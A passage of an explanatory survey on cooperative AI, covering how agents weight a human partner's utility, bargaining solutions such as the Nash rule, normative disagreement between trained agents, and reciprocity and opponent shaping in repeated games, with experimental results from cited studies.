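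The planner's loss to SAP is surprising because the planner computed the best advice under its human model. The researchers had to simplify that model to make planning feasible, and the calculation still took about 12 hours. They also suspect that the planner relied too heavily on a model that was bound to be inexact, whereas SAP used its model only to choose a single number.

### A formula for the weight

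Shapira and Azaria wanted a way to choose β without simulating people. Their agent, SARL ("socially aware reinforcement learning"), calculates β from two inputs. The first, μ, is the human model's accuracy, measured as the share of single steps it predicts correctly. The second, ρ, is the correlation between the total rewards of agents and humans in the recorded games. The derivation also uses H, the most the agent could expect to earn, and L, a low return, but neither remains in the final formula.

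The derivation assumes that an agent pursuing only the human's utility will succeed completely, because the human will help, and that the agent's own earnings will follow in proportion to the correlation. It then earns L + ρ(H − L). An agent pursuing its own utility relies on the human model, so Shapira and Azaria assume it earns L + m(H − L), where m is how accurate the model turns out to be in use. Combining the two in proportion to β gives the agent's expected return,

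v = β[L + m(H − L)] + (1 − β)[L + ρ(H − L)].

In their first formula, m is simply μ. The return is then a straight line in β, so the best β is 1 if the model's accuracy exceeds the correlation and 0 if it falls short. But they doubt that a model keeps its accuracy once an agent optimises against it. Their second formula sets m = (1 − β)μ, which means that a fully selfish agent's model becomes useless. The third, which they consider more realistic, has the accuracy fall by half, with m = (1 − β/2)μ. The expected return is then

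v = L + (H − L)[μβ(1 − β/2) + ρ(1 − β)].

Its slope is (H − L)[μ(1 − β) − ρ], which is zero when

β = 1 − ρ/μ.

The curve bends downwards, so this is a maximum. The formula makes the agent more altruistic when the parties' utilities rise and fall together, and more selfish when its model of the human is accurate.

### SARL on the road and in the cleaning game

Shapira and Azaria recruited 470 people to play their original road game, each once against one agent. SARL's β was 0.13 because the correlation was high and the human model was rather inaccurate. The selfish planner and the agent that maximised social welfare used the same human model as SARL, while the other agents in the table followed simple rules.

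| Agent | Agent's average score | Human's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | −2.29 | −0.86 |
| Aggressive | −16.27 | −18.40 |
| Selfish planner (β = 1) | −5.33 | −6.03 |
| Social welfare (β = 0.5) | −2.35 | −4.09 |
| SARL (β = 0.13) | 15.87 | 17.12 |

SARL was the only agent with a positive average score, and its partners also did better than the other agents' partners. A crash scores well over 100 points less than a safe crossing, so about one fewer crash in every six games could account for SARL's 21-point lead over the selfish planner. People also rated SARL the least aggressive and most generous agent, though not the most predictable.

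The comparison with the selfish planner has a weakness, because the planner's results come from an earlier study by Shapira and Azaria. The social-welfare agent was tested in the same study as SARL, and SARL beat it by 18 points. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 added only 3 points, so giving the human equal weight fell far short of matching SARL.

In the second game, 412 people cleaned up dirt together with an agent on three different maps. Players lost 5 points for moving and 1 for staying still, and both received 100 points when all the dirt was gone. Each player therefore benefited from finishing the work but scored higher if the other did it. SARL's β was 0.42, 0.74 and 0.62 on the three maps. The scores appear to be in hundreds of points.

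| Agent | Agent's average score | Human's average score | Times the human stayed still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 1.11 | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| Trained on its own score | 1.10 | 0.11 | 8.8 |
| Plans an efficient route to the dirt | 0.83 | 0.86 | 2.6 |
| SARL | 1.19 | 0.64 | 1.2 |

SARL and the agent trained on its own score used the same learning method and the same human model, so comparing them isolates the effect of the weight. SARL earned 8% more than that agent and 7% more than the one that never moved. Shapira and Azaria report that SARL's lead over every other agent was statistically significant, but the lead is small.

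People stayed still far more often with the selfish agents, which Shapira and Azaria interpret partly as revenge. If so, it did the agents little harm, since an agent that did no work still earned 1.11. People must have cleaned up without its help in most games. The weight made a much larger difference to the humans, whose average score rose from 0.11 to 0.64. An owner who cared only about the agent's score would gain little from a considerate agent in this game.

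### How far to trust the formula

The results show that SARL's weights worked well in these games. They give less support to the formula itself, because its assumptions were chosen rather than measured. Suppose a fully selfish agent's model loses a share c of its accuracy, instead of exactly half. The best weight is then

β = (1 − ρ/μ)/(2c).

β is half of Shapira and Azaria's value if the model loses all its accuracy, as in the second formula, and twice their value if it loses a quarter of its accuracy. On the road, that would mean 0.065 or 0.26 instead of 0.13. The experiment did not include either value, so SARL's success can't show which assumption is right.

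The formula can give a β below 0, when ρ exceeds μ, or above 1, when ρ is negative. Both can happen in the single-choice version of the narrow road. With a model accuracy of 0.85 and all four outcomes counted equally, the correlation between the drivers' payoffs is 0.99, mainly because a crash is terrible for both, and β is −0.17. Without the crash, the correlation is 0.79 and β is 0.08. With only the two orderly crossings, the correlation is −1 and β is 2.18. A β above 1 would put a negative weight on the human's utility, so the agent would give up some of its own utility to reduce the human's. A designer can cut off such values at 0 or 1, but the result still depends on which outcomes happened to be in the data.

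Cutting off an agent's weight on its own utility, β, at 0 can be disastrous. Shapira and Azaria tried an agent with β = 0 in the road game. It pulled into the lower row and stayed there forever to avoid disturbing the human, and since it lost a point at every step, its score fell without limit. Under the formula's assumptions, the high correlation should have made this agent nearly as successful as possible. But the correlation came from games in which both players were trying to get across, so it was no guide to what would happen when one of them stopped trying. Even a small weight on its own utility gives an agent a reason to move on once the human has passed.

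Another problem is that the weighted sum depends on how the utilities are scaled, as social welfare does, but the formula gives the same β whatever the scale. If the human's points are multiplied by 10, an agent with β = 0.5 behaves like one with β = 0.09 in the original units. Both players in SARL's games scored points under the same rules, so the raw units were a natural choice, but minutes and litres have no natural common scale. With the averages for the four roads, SAP's weight of 0.58 means the agent will recommend up to 17 extra minutes of driving to save a litre. The same weight applied to raw minutes and litres would allow only 1.4 minutes.

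A weighted sum also rules out some compromises, whatever value the designer gives β. In the earlier traffic example, an operator's agent with a low β recommends the town centre, the driver's favourite, and switches to the tunnel when β passes about 0.24. It never recommends the ring road, the compromise between them, because some mixture of the other two routes would be better for both parties.

### Taking turns

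A fixed weight is also awkward when two parties face the same situation repeatedly. On the narrow road, an agent with β below 0.5 always prefers the human to cross first, and one with β above 0.5 always prefers to cross first itself. Neither agent would choose to alternate, although alternating would give each driver 25 on average. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado (2023) notes that people who meet more than once can solve this kind of problem by taking turns giving way.

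Azaria suggests a version of the weighted objective in which the agent alternates between pursuing the human's utility and pursuing its own. A parameter τ sets the share of time the agent spends on its own utility and, like β, should depend on how far the two utilities differ. The agent needs some way to show which phase it is in, such as a gesture. Azaria expects people to take advantage of the phases devoted to their utility and then to cooperate when the agent pursues its own.

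An agent that completely ignores its own utility during a polite phase could end up much worse off, as the stranded agent with β = 0 shows. Azaria therefore recommends alternating between a β close to 0 and a β close to 1, rather than exactly 0 and 1. (The paper's labels for these phases, "altruism" and "selfish", are swapped relative to its formula.) Azaria reports no test of the idea. SAP doesn't keep track of turns, although its two-day exchange of a short journey for an economical one looks similar. Its recommendations depend only on the day's roads and a fixed weight.

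### Other ways to learn consideration

An agent may be able to learn when to concede without giving any weight to the other party's utility. Azaria and colleagues' path-advice agent predicts how likely people are to follow, ignore or shorten each path, and recommends the one with the highest expected utility for itself. Its advice did better than advice that served only the agent or only the person, and people were satisfied with it.

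*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in negotiations with people. An agent and a person exchanged messages to divide up books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each of them, up to a total of 10, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Some agents had a "selfish" reward, their own points. Others had a "fair" reward, their own points minus 0.75 times the gap between the two parties' points. The fair reward equals the weighted objective with β = 0.25 when the agent is ahead, but it puts a negative weight on the partner's points when the agent is behind.

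The researchers also varied the agent's training partner. The usual partner was a model that imitated people's past negotiations, about 80% of which had ended in a deal. It accepted bad offers so readily that a selfish agent never learned to compromise. The other partners were agents that had already trained with a selfish or fair reward. Talks that reached 20 messages ended with nothing for either party. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six resulting agents.

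| Agent's reward | Partner in training | Human's points | Agent's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation of people | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5.2% |
| Selfish | Imitation of people | 4.70 | 5.58 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 6.18 | 5.90 | 9.7% |

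The selfish agent that trained against a stubborn partner produced the most total points and the most points for the human. It had learned from failed negotiations that a partner who gets too little will not agree. A fair reward also led to fewer failed negotiations, whichever partner the agent trained with.

The six agents' own scores, however, did not differ significantly. The fair agents scored slightly more than the ordinary selfish one, which fits Azaria's argument, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that considering the other party raises an agent's own earnings. It does show that a selfish agent trained with a good partner can learn to leave people with more.

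Simulations without people often find that groups of considerate agents do well. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), language-model agents instructed to be prosocial ended with resources worth 343 on average, compared with 300 for selfish ones, who often delivered less than they had promised. Because this compares one kind of group with another, it doesn't show that a single agent gains by being considerate when the others are selfish. Some selfish agents reached the highest individual totals.

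*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how much weight agents in a group need to give one another's rewards. The agents agree in advance to exchange a fixed share of their rewards, and the "self-interest level" is the largest share each can keep while cooperation is still in everyone's interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, it is just under 60%. A small error in the weight can greatly reduce the group's reward. In one apple-harvesting game with seven agents, the group collected 540 when each agent kept 29% of its own reward, but only 295 when each kept 33%.

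The agents in the exchange are all bound by the same agreement, so each has a reason to help the others. With Azaria's objective, an agent that deals with a person can change only its own weight and has to rely on the person to respond.

All the weighted objectives also require some measure of the other party's utility. In the experiments with people, the researchers set the scoring rules, so the agents knew what counted as a good result for each participant. Shapira and Azaria suggest inverse reinforcement learning for cases where the agent doesn't know this. The agent would also have to separate what people want for themselves from their concern for others, since a driver who gives way may be generous or just not in a hurry. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) model each party as weighing its own welfare against that of others, and find that an observer can infer both a party's rewards and its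 altruism.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) examines a simpler substitute, in which an agent values another's situation as if it were in that situation itself. One test deliberately made this estimate wrong by having the agents value apples differently. Their returns were still more equal than those of agents that knew one another's true rewards. With an objective that penalised inequality, the poorest agent received 224, compared with 117 when the agents knew the true rewards. With an objective based on social value orientation, the figures were 121 and 16. The test used artificial agents and measured how equal their returns were, so it doesn't show whether an agent with a wrong estimate of a person's utility would still earn more for itself.

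## Choosing among outcomes that favour different parties

Suppose the owner of an old car won't sell it for less than $6,000, and a buyer will pay up to $9,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but every dollar one gains costs the other a dollar. Even if they agree to care about each other's utility, they still need a way to choose a price.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the standard model of this situation. If the parties agree, they can reach certain pairs of utilities. If they don't, they get the disagreement point (d_A, d_B), which in the car example is the result of no sale. They can also agree to let chance decide, so the available outcomes include any random mixture of two others. Many outcomes are better than disagreement for both parties, but the parties rank those outcomes differently.

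### Three rules for dividing a gain

Economists have proposed several rules for picking one outcome. All of them consider only outcomes that leave neither party worse off than disagreement.

- The utilitarian rule maximises social welfare, u_A + u_B. It is the weighted objective with β = 0.5.
- The Nash rule maximises (u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B), the product of the parties' gains over disagreement.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, which usually makes them equal.

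Suppose A and B are dividing ten units of a divisible good. Each unit is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and both get nothing if they disagree. If A receives x units and B receives the rest, A's utility is x and B's is 20 − 2x. The sum of their utilities, 20 − x, is largest at x = 0. The product, x(20 − 2x), is largest at x = 5. Their utilities are equal at x = 6⅔.

| Rule | Units to A | Units to B | Utilities (A, B) | Total |
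|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 10 | (0, 20) | 20 |
| Nash | 5 | 5 | (5, 10) | 15 |
| Egalitarian | 6⅔ | 3⅓ | (6.7, 6.7) | 13.3 |

The utilitarian rule gives every unit to B, who benefits more from each one. A then gains nothing over disagreement and has no reason to accept. The egalitarian rule gives most of the units to A because A benefits less from each one, and the total benefit is a third lower than under the utilitarian rule.

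The egalitarian rule can also choose compromises that a weighted sum never would. In the earlier traffic example, suppose both parties get 0 if the driver ignores the app. The lower of the two utilities is 7 for the town centre, 12 for the ring road and 10 for the tunnel, so an egalitarian app that has to pick one route recommends the ring road.

Two of the rules depend directly on the disagreement point, so a party that can change that point can change the deal. If A has another offer worth 4, the Nash rule gives A seven units instead of five, and the egalitarian rule gives A eight. A party therefore has a reason to find a good alternative before negotiating, or to pretend to have one.

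### What the rules assume about comparing people

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both need the parties' utilities to be on a common scale. Halving B's utilities, so that a unit is worth 1 to both parties, doesn't change B's preferences. But the egalitarian rule now splits the units equally, and the utilitarian rule ranks all divisions equally. The Nash rule gives each party five units in both cases, because halving one party's gains halves every product, so the same division still has the largest product.

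Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, asks whether it makes sense to add or equalise utility numbers that have no common meaning. Even when the numbers do have a common meaning, such as willingness to pay, ignoring their scale can be a principle of justice. Your share then doesn't depend on how intensely the other person wants the thing, and you can't take advantage of someone who would pay little for it.

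Nash arrived at the product by listing conditions that a fair bargain between two equally skilled people should meet:

- No other available outcome is better for both.
- If the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.
- If the parties' positions are symmetrical, they gain equally.
- The units used to measure either party's utility make no difference.

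Only the product rule meets all four conditions. In the ten-unit example, if A's utility is measured in fives and B's in tens, they become x/5 and 2 − x/5. These always add up to 2 and the positions are symmetrical, so each party must get 1, which means five units. For a set of another shape, Nash rescales the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1), and shows that no available pair of utilities then adds up to more than 2. The set therefore fits inside a larger symmetrical one whose solution is (1, 1), and by the second condition that solution also applies to the original set.

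That second condition is the most disputed. Suppose A has room for only six units. The Nash rule still gives A five, because the limit removes only outcomes that the rule would not have selected anyway. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a well-known alternative, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. This rule also gives A five units in the original example, but only 3.75 here, because the most A could get has fallen from 10 to 6.

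The Nash rule is a compromise between the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Rachmilevitch reports that, for two parties, it is the only continuous, scale-independent rule that always gives each party at least the smaller of the payoffs it would get under those two rules. In the ten-unit example, those minimums are 0 for A and 6.7 for B. With three or more parties, no scale-independent rule always meets such minimums.

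The Nash rule does not require comparing utilities between people, but it does depend on their attitudes to risk, because utilities are defined by preferences among gambles. Suppose A's utility is the square root of the number of units, so that A is indifferent between 2.5 units for certain and a coin toss for all ten. If the other party is an agent that maximises expected points, and is therefore risk-neutral, the product of their utilities is largest when A gets 3⅓ units. The agent would get two-thirds of the units when bargaining with a person as cautious as A, and it is hard to see why caution should reduce the person's share that much.

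Nash also assumed that each party knows the other's preferences completely. An agent dealing with a person has only an estimate.

### A coin toss on the narrow road

Each orderly crossing on the narrow road gives the two drivers a total of 50, so the crossings tie under the utilitarian rule. If a standstill at (0, 0) is the disagreement point, each crossing has a Nash product of 30 × 20 = 600. The fair coin used earlier as a traffic light is worth 25 to each driver, which gives a product of 625 and raises the smaller gain from 20 to 25. The coin therefore ranks above both crossings under the Nash and egalitarian rules, and ties with them under the utilitarian rule. Nash noted that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who gains.

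The rules agree because the drivers are in symmetrical positions. Suppose the agent is driving an ambulance, and crossing first is worth 60 to it rather than 30. The utilitarian rule now always sends the agent first, for a total of 80 rather than 50. The Nash rule also always sends the agent first. Under the egalitarian rule, the agent goes first in only one meeting out of five, which gives each driver 28 on average.

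The two drivers might instead follow different rules while seeing the same random signal. If the agent is utilitarian and the human egalitarian, both go and crash in four meetings out of five. If the agent is egalitarian and the human utilitarian, both wait in four meetings out of five. Each driver's rule treats the two of them impartially, yet they would do better if either one adopted the other's rule.

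### When well-meaning agents disagree about fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this problem normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). They consider companies that separately train agents to act for them, then deploy the agents without first agreeing on what counts as fair.

One simple test is a repeated game in which two players each choose a concert, Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, they get (4, 1). If both choose Stravinsky, they get (2, 2), and if they choose differently, both get 0. Bach has the larger total, Stravinsky has the more equal payoffs, and tossing a coin between them gives an average of (3, 1.5), which has the largest Nash product. Each of these outcomes is therefore supported by a reasonable principle. Other outcomes lack such support, even when neither player could do better without the other doing worse.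 For example, no impartial rule would favour (1, 11) over (15, 10), even though the second player prefers it.

Some of the agents used a version of tit-for-tat, a strategy that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with punishment. Each of these agents learned to cooperate according to one welfare rule and to punish a partner that departed from it. The rule was either utilitarian or "inequity-averse", which scores an outcome by the sum of the rewards minus a penalty for the gap between them. An earlier draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems* by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the average payoffs per round over 40 training runs.

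| Pair of agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents coordinated almost perfectly with others that followed the same rule, even if they had never met. When their rules differed, they never chose the same concert for long, though no player in this game can gain from a mismatch.

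Leaving the welfare rule out of the design doesn't avoid the problem. Another method, LOLA, has no stated welfare rule, and each learner considers how its own changes will affect what the other learns. Different training runs settled on payoffs near (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2). Agents from the same run averaged (2.69, 1.34), but agents from different runs averaged only (1.30, 0.70). In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from different runs cooperated without trouble because that game has one obvious way to cooperate. A designer who tested only on such games would have missed the failure.

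The second test, a version of the Coin Game, adds a temptation to defect. Two players move around a grid with two kinds of coin. They can pick up a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one player more than the other. A "disagreement" coin is for one player alone. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the largest total. A player who cares about equality thinks it fair for the one who gains less to take a disagreement coin now and then. A utilitarian partner sees this as cheating and punishes it.

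Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of players so that 1 is the best result under one of the two rules and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate. A utilitarian first player and an inequity-averse second player scored 0.12, but with the rules swapped, the pair scored 0.92. The conflict probably arises only when the player who gains less wants compensation and the other refuses to give it. If the player who gains more is willing to compensate and the other doesn't ask, neither has anything to punish.

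### Agents that accept more than one rule

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a "norm-adaptive" agent, which has a set of acceptable rules instead of one. It starts with one rule and picks again from the set if its partner seems to be following another acceptable rule. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its rules.

In the Coin Game, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player accepted both rules, and to 0.91 when the first player did. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only if they accepted no rule in common.

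Flexibility has a price, however. The earlier draft tried a simple protocol in which each agent announces its acceptable rules and the pair picks at random from those they share. These are the resulting payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 insists on equality | Player 2 accepts both rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists on the larger total** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both rules** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

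If both agents are flexible, player 1 can gain by becoming stubborn (4 rather than 3), and so can player 2 (2 rather than 1.5). If both become stubborn, they get nothing. These payoffs have the structure of Chicken, so the disagreement about concerts has turned into a disagreement about who should be flexible. The same protocol would be harmless if the players only wanted to make the same choice and didn't mind which, because neither would lose anything by accepting everything.

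Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can entirely remove this trade-off. Suppose each rule's outcome is an equilibrium, so that neither agent can be exploited. Player 1 insists on the larger total and player 2 on equality. If player 1 could average more than 2 against this partner, it would have a reason to abandon the equal outcome, which would then not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't average more than 1. The most they can get is therefore (2, 1), whereas two flexible agents would get (3, 1.5). An agent that does better than this against stubborn partners with other rules must be exploitable by some of them.

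These experiments are small. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, and the researchers wrote the list of acceptable rules by hand. With a longer list, the agents would also have to settle how likely each shared rule should be, and they would disagree about that too.

The companies could avoid the problem by agreeing on a rule before training. According to the earlier draft, full coordination of this kind will probably become impractical as systems grow more complex, and it suggests looking for limited agreements that secure most of the benefit. Agents could also discuss the principles themselves, which is more realistic now that many agents are language models. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that AI negotiators will be prone to failures of cooperation unless they share an understanding of values and norms, and that language models could make commitments to each other based on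 values. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), language-model agents with different ethical instructions negotiated over how to allocate resources. Agents with a strongly misaligned partner tended to contest its proposals and push it towards a fairer allocation. This is encouraging, but perhaps agents could also be persuaded to adopt a less fair rule.

### People bargaining with competitive, cooperative and fair agents

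None of those experiments included people. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) tested five agents with human partners in Deal or No Deal, the game of books, hats and balls that Chawla and colleagues also used. In this version, the players can exchange only proposals, up to ten in total, and neither knows what an item is worth to the other.

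The researchers trained more than 100 agents without any human data. Most learned in rounds, and in each round a new agent trained against a mixture of the earlier ones. During a game, these agents search through possible continuations while estimating the partner's private values and which kind of partner they are facing. The researchers then had all the agents play each other, and chose five:

- two "competitive" agents, which earned the most for themselves against strong opponents;
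- a "cooperative" agent, which did best on the pair's total and on the Nash product;
- a "fair" agent, whose games ended with the smallest gaps between the players;
- an agent that had learned by ordinary self-play, without search.

The labels describe how the agents behaved with other agents, and they don't always match what the agents were built to pursue. One of the competitive agents used a search that penalised inequality. The cooperative agent and the fair agent both searched for the largest product of the two players' points, which is the Nash rule with a disagreement point of (0, 0).

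129 people played 547 games against these agents, and another 217 people played 483 games against each other. Every point was worth 10 cents.

| Agent | Human's points | Agent's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |
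| Two humans | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |

The two competitive agents earned less than any of the others, although they had been among the highest earners against other agents. The ordinary self-play agent earned the most, but its partners earned less as a result.

People and agents reached a deal in 96.2% of games, compared with 99.8% for pairs of humans. Pairs with an agent also scored fewer points than human pairs. Failed negotiations accounted for less than a third of that gap, and the rest came from deals that gave items to the player who valued them less.

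Li and colleagues conclude that only the fair agent achieved social welfare comparable to that of human pairs. They suggest two possible reasons. Its training mixture gave weight to many different strategies, which may have prepared it for many kinds of partner, and its search scored outcomes by the product of both players' points instead of its own points. Neither is enough alone, since the cooperative agent used the same product and the competitive agents trained with similar mixtures. The cooperative agent may have relied too much on conventions it had learned from other agents, since its Nash product fell from 44.5 with a copy of itself to 41.4 with people, while the fair agent's rose from 42.6 to 44.2.

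The difference between these two agents could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the average of the two players' points overlap, at 6.34 to 7.01 with the fair agent and 6.11 to 6.75 with the cooperative one. The comparison with human pairs has a further weakness, because the researchers excluded games that ran past the two-minute limit, which were 15.2% of the games with agents and 6.3% of those between people. Agents took about ten seconds over each move, so long, difficult negotiations were probably the most likely to be excluded.

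When the fair agent was paired with people, its partners earned 1.41 points more than it did, the widest gap in the table, so it was not fair in the sense for which the researchers had chosen it. It did better than the cooperative agent by the utilitarian and Nash rules but worse by the egalitarian rule, since the worse-off side averaged 5.98 points with the fair agent and 6.17 with the cooperative one. An owner who cared only about the agent's own score would have picked the self-play agent, which scored 6.50.

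*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues from other experiments with this game that a training objective can't reliably make an agent follow a fairness norm, and that a separate mechanism should enforce the norm while the agent is running. The fair agent's results with people support the first claim. Enforcing the norm this way is harder in a game like this one, because checking whether a deal is fair requires knowing what the items are worth to the other player, and those values are private.

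## Keeping cooperation going without being exploited

An agent that always gives weight to the other party's utility is easy to exploit. If it maximises social welfare in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who notices can defect every time and earn 5 per round while the agent earns 0. The agent will keep cooperating indefinitely, because their combined payoff of 5 is still higher than the 2 they would get from mutual defection (1 each).

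*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated so readily at low reasoning effort that agents trained only to maximise their own reward learned to exploit it.

In a single encounter, the agent can avoid exploitation only by defecting. If the two parties will meet again, the agent can also make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now.

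### What repetition changes

Suppose that after each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma there is a probability w of another round. Both players use permanent retaliation, which means that they cooperate until the other defects and then defect in every later round. A player who keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in each later one, which comes to 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, or

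w ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At w = 0.5 the game lasts only two rounds on average, so the players don't need a long future together to cooperate. Impatience has the same effect as a lower chance of meeting again. A player who sees a 70% chance of another round and values its payoffs at 80% of today's has an effective w of 0.56.

For cooperation to last, the players must not know which round will be the last. If they know, both defect in that round because doing so can't affect later rounds. Since they will defect in the final round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* contrasts this single equilibrium of constant defection with the many equilibria that exist when players expect to meet again.

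The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, describes how many equilibria a repeated game can have. If the players care enough about the future, almost any average payoffs that some pattern of play can produce can also be produced by an equilibrium. The only requirement is that each player gets more than the payoff the others could hold that player down to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

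The drawback is that repetition can sustain almost any division of the gains. Suppose player 1 defects in every second round while player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 then averages 4 per round and player 2 averages 1.5. This is unfair, but if player 1 threatens to defect permanently if player 2 resists, player 2 does better to accept it whenever w is above about 0.84. So even when repetition makes cooperation possible, the players still need some rule for dividing the gains.

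### How much to punish

Permanent retaliation is a poor strategy for players who make mistakes, since one slip ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A forgiving variant sometimes cooperates even after a defection. Players can also cap the punishment, for example by both defecting for two rounds and then starting afresh.

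The table shows how likely another round must be for always cooperating to be the other player's best strategy, and what happens after one accidental defection when both players follow the same rule.

| Rule | Lowest w | After one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 0.50 | Both defect for good |
| Two rounds of punishment | 0.62 | Cooperation resumes after two rounds |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | The players take turns defecting |
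| Tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in five | 0.83 | Cooperation resumes after four retaliations on average |

A player facing an agent that uses tit-for-tat can defect once and then return to cooperating. This gains the player 2 points now but loses 3 in the next round if there is one, so the player doesn't benefit if the chance w of another round is at least 2/3. If the agent forgives a share g of defections, the expected loss in the next round falls to 3(1 − g). Even when another round is certain, occasional defection benefits the player if the agent forgives more than a third of defections.

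Under the two-round cap, a defector gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each round of punishment, so deterring defection requires w + w² to be at least 1. A one-round cap would never be enough, because the single loss would only equal the gain, and it would come later and might not come at all. With two rounds, the players lose 9 points between them after a mistake, and then its effects end. Two tit-for-tat players average 2.5 each while they take turns defecting, and if occasional mistakes continue, their long-run average falls to 2.25.

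Where actions come in degrees, like prices or bids, an agent can limit the size of a punishment as well as its length. The other party's loss only has to be slightly larger than what it gained by defecting. Harsher punishment makes mistakes more harmful without improving deterrence.

Tit-for-tat became famous through computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. It won on total score, although it never outscored the opponent it was playing. Its success doesn't carry over to every game. On the narrow road, two drivers who copy each other and both begin by waiting will wait forever. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms across the 144 types of two-player, two-action game. A generalised tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently elsewhere, and several no-regret methods also performed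 poorly.

### Shaping what the other party learns

All these rules reward and punish the other party's actions. An agent can also consider how its behaviour affects what the other party learns. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* illustrates this with a game in which two friends prefer different concerts. If one always goes to hear Stravinsky, a friend who learns by trial and error is never rewarded for choosing Bach and soon stops choosing it. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the other party isn't an opponent.

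The first such method was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be numbers that determine the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A naive learner treats the other player as fixed and moves θ₁ in whichever direction increases V₁. A LOLA learner expects the other player to take a naive learning step too, and maximises its own payoff after that step. With one number per player, its update is

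θ₁ ← θ₁ + a · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + a · b · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where a and b are the sizes of the two players' learning steps.

The first added term is the naive update. The second is the shaping term, which is a product of two derivatives. The derivative ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the agent gains if the other player's policy changes, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ measures how a change in the agent's own policy affects the other player's incentive to make that change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent gains if the other player cooperates more, and the other player has more reason to cooperate if the agent rewards cooperation. The shaping term therefore pushes the agent towards reciprocity.

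In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat without being programmed to reciprocate. But LOLA requires the other player's policy and payoffs, or estimates of them. It also assumes that the other player is naive, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. Piche and colleagues point out that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

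Piche and colleagues instead adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. A player's advantage is how much better an action turned out for that player than expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens actions in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(now) + c · (discounted sum of A₁ in earlier rounds) · A₂(now),

where A₂ is the other player's advantage and c is a constant. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the added term strengthens actions that help the other player. If they have gone badly, it weakens them.

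Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning made several open language models greedy in all three games they tried, even though language models tend to start out fairly cooperative. Models trained with Advantage Alignment earned more together and stopped cooperating with greedy players. When a naive learner trained against a fixed copy of such a model, it learned to cooperate instead of exploiting it. Advantage Alignment needs the other player's rewards during training but not afterwards.

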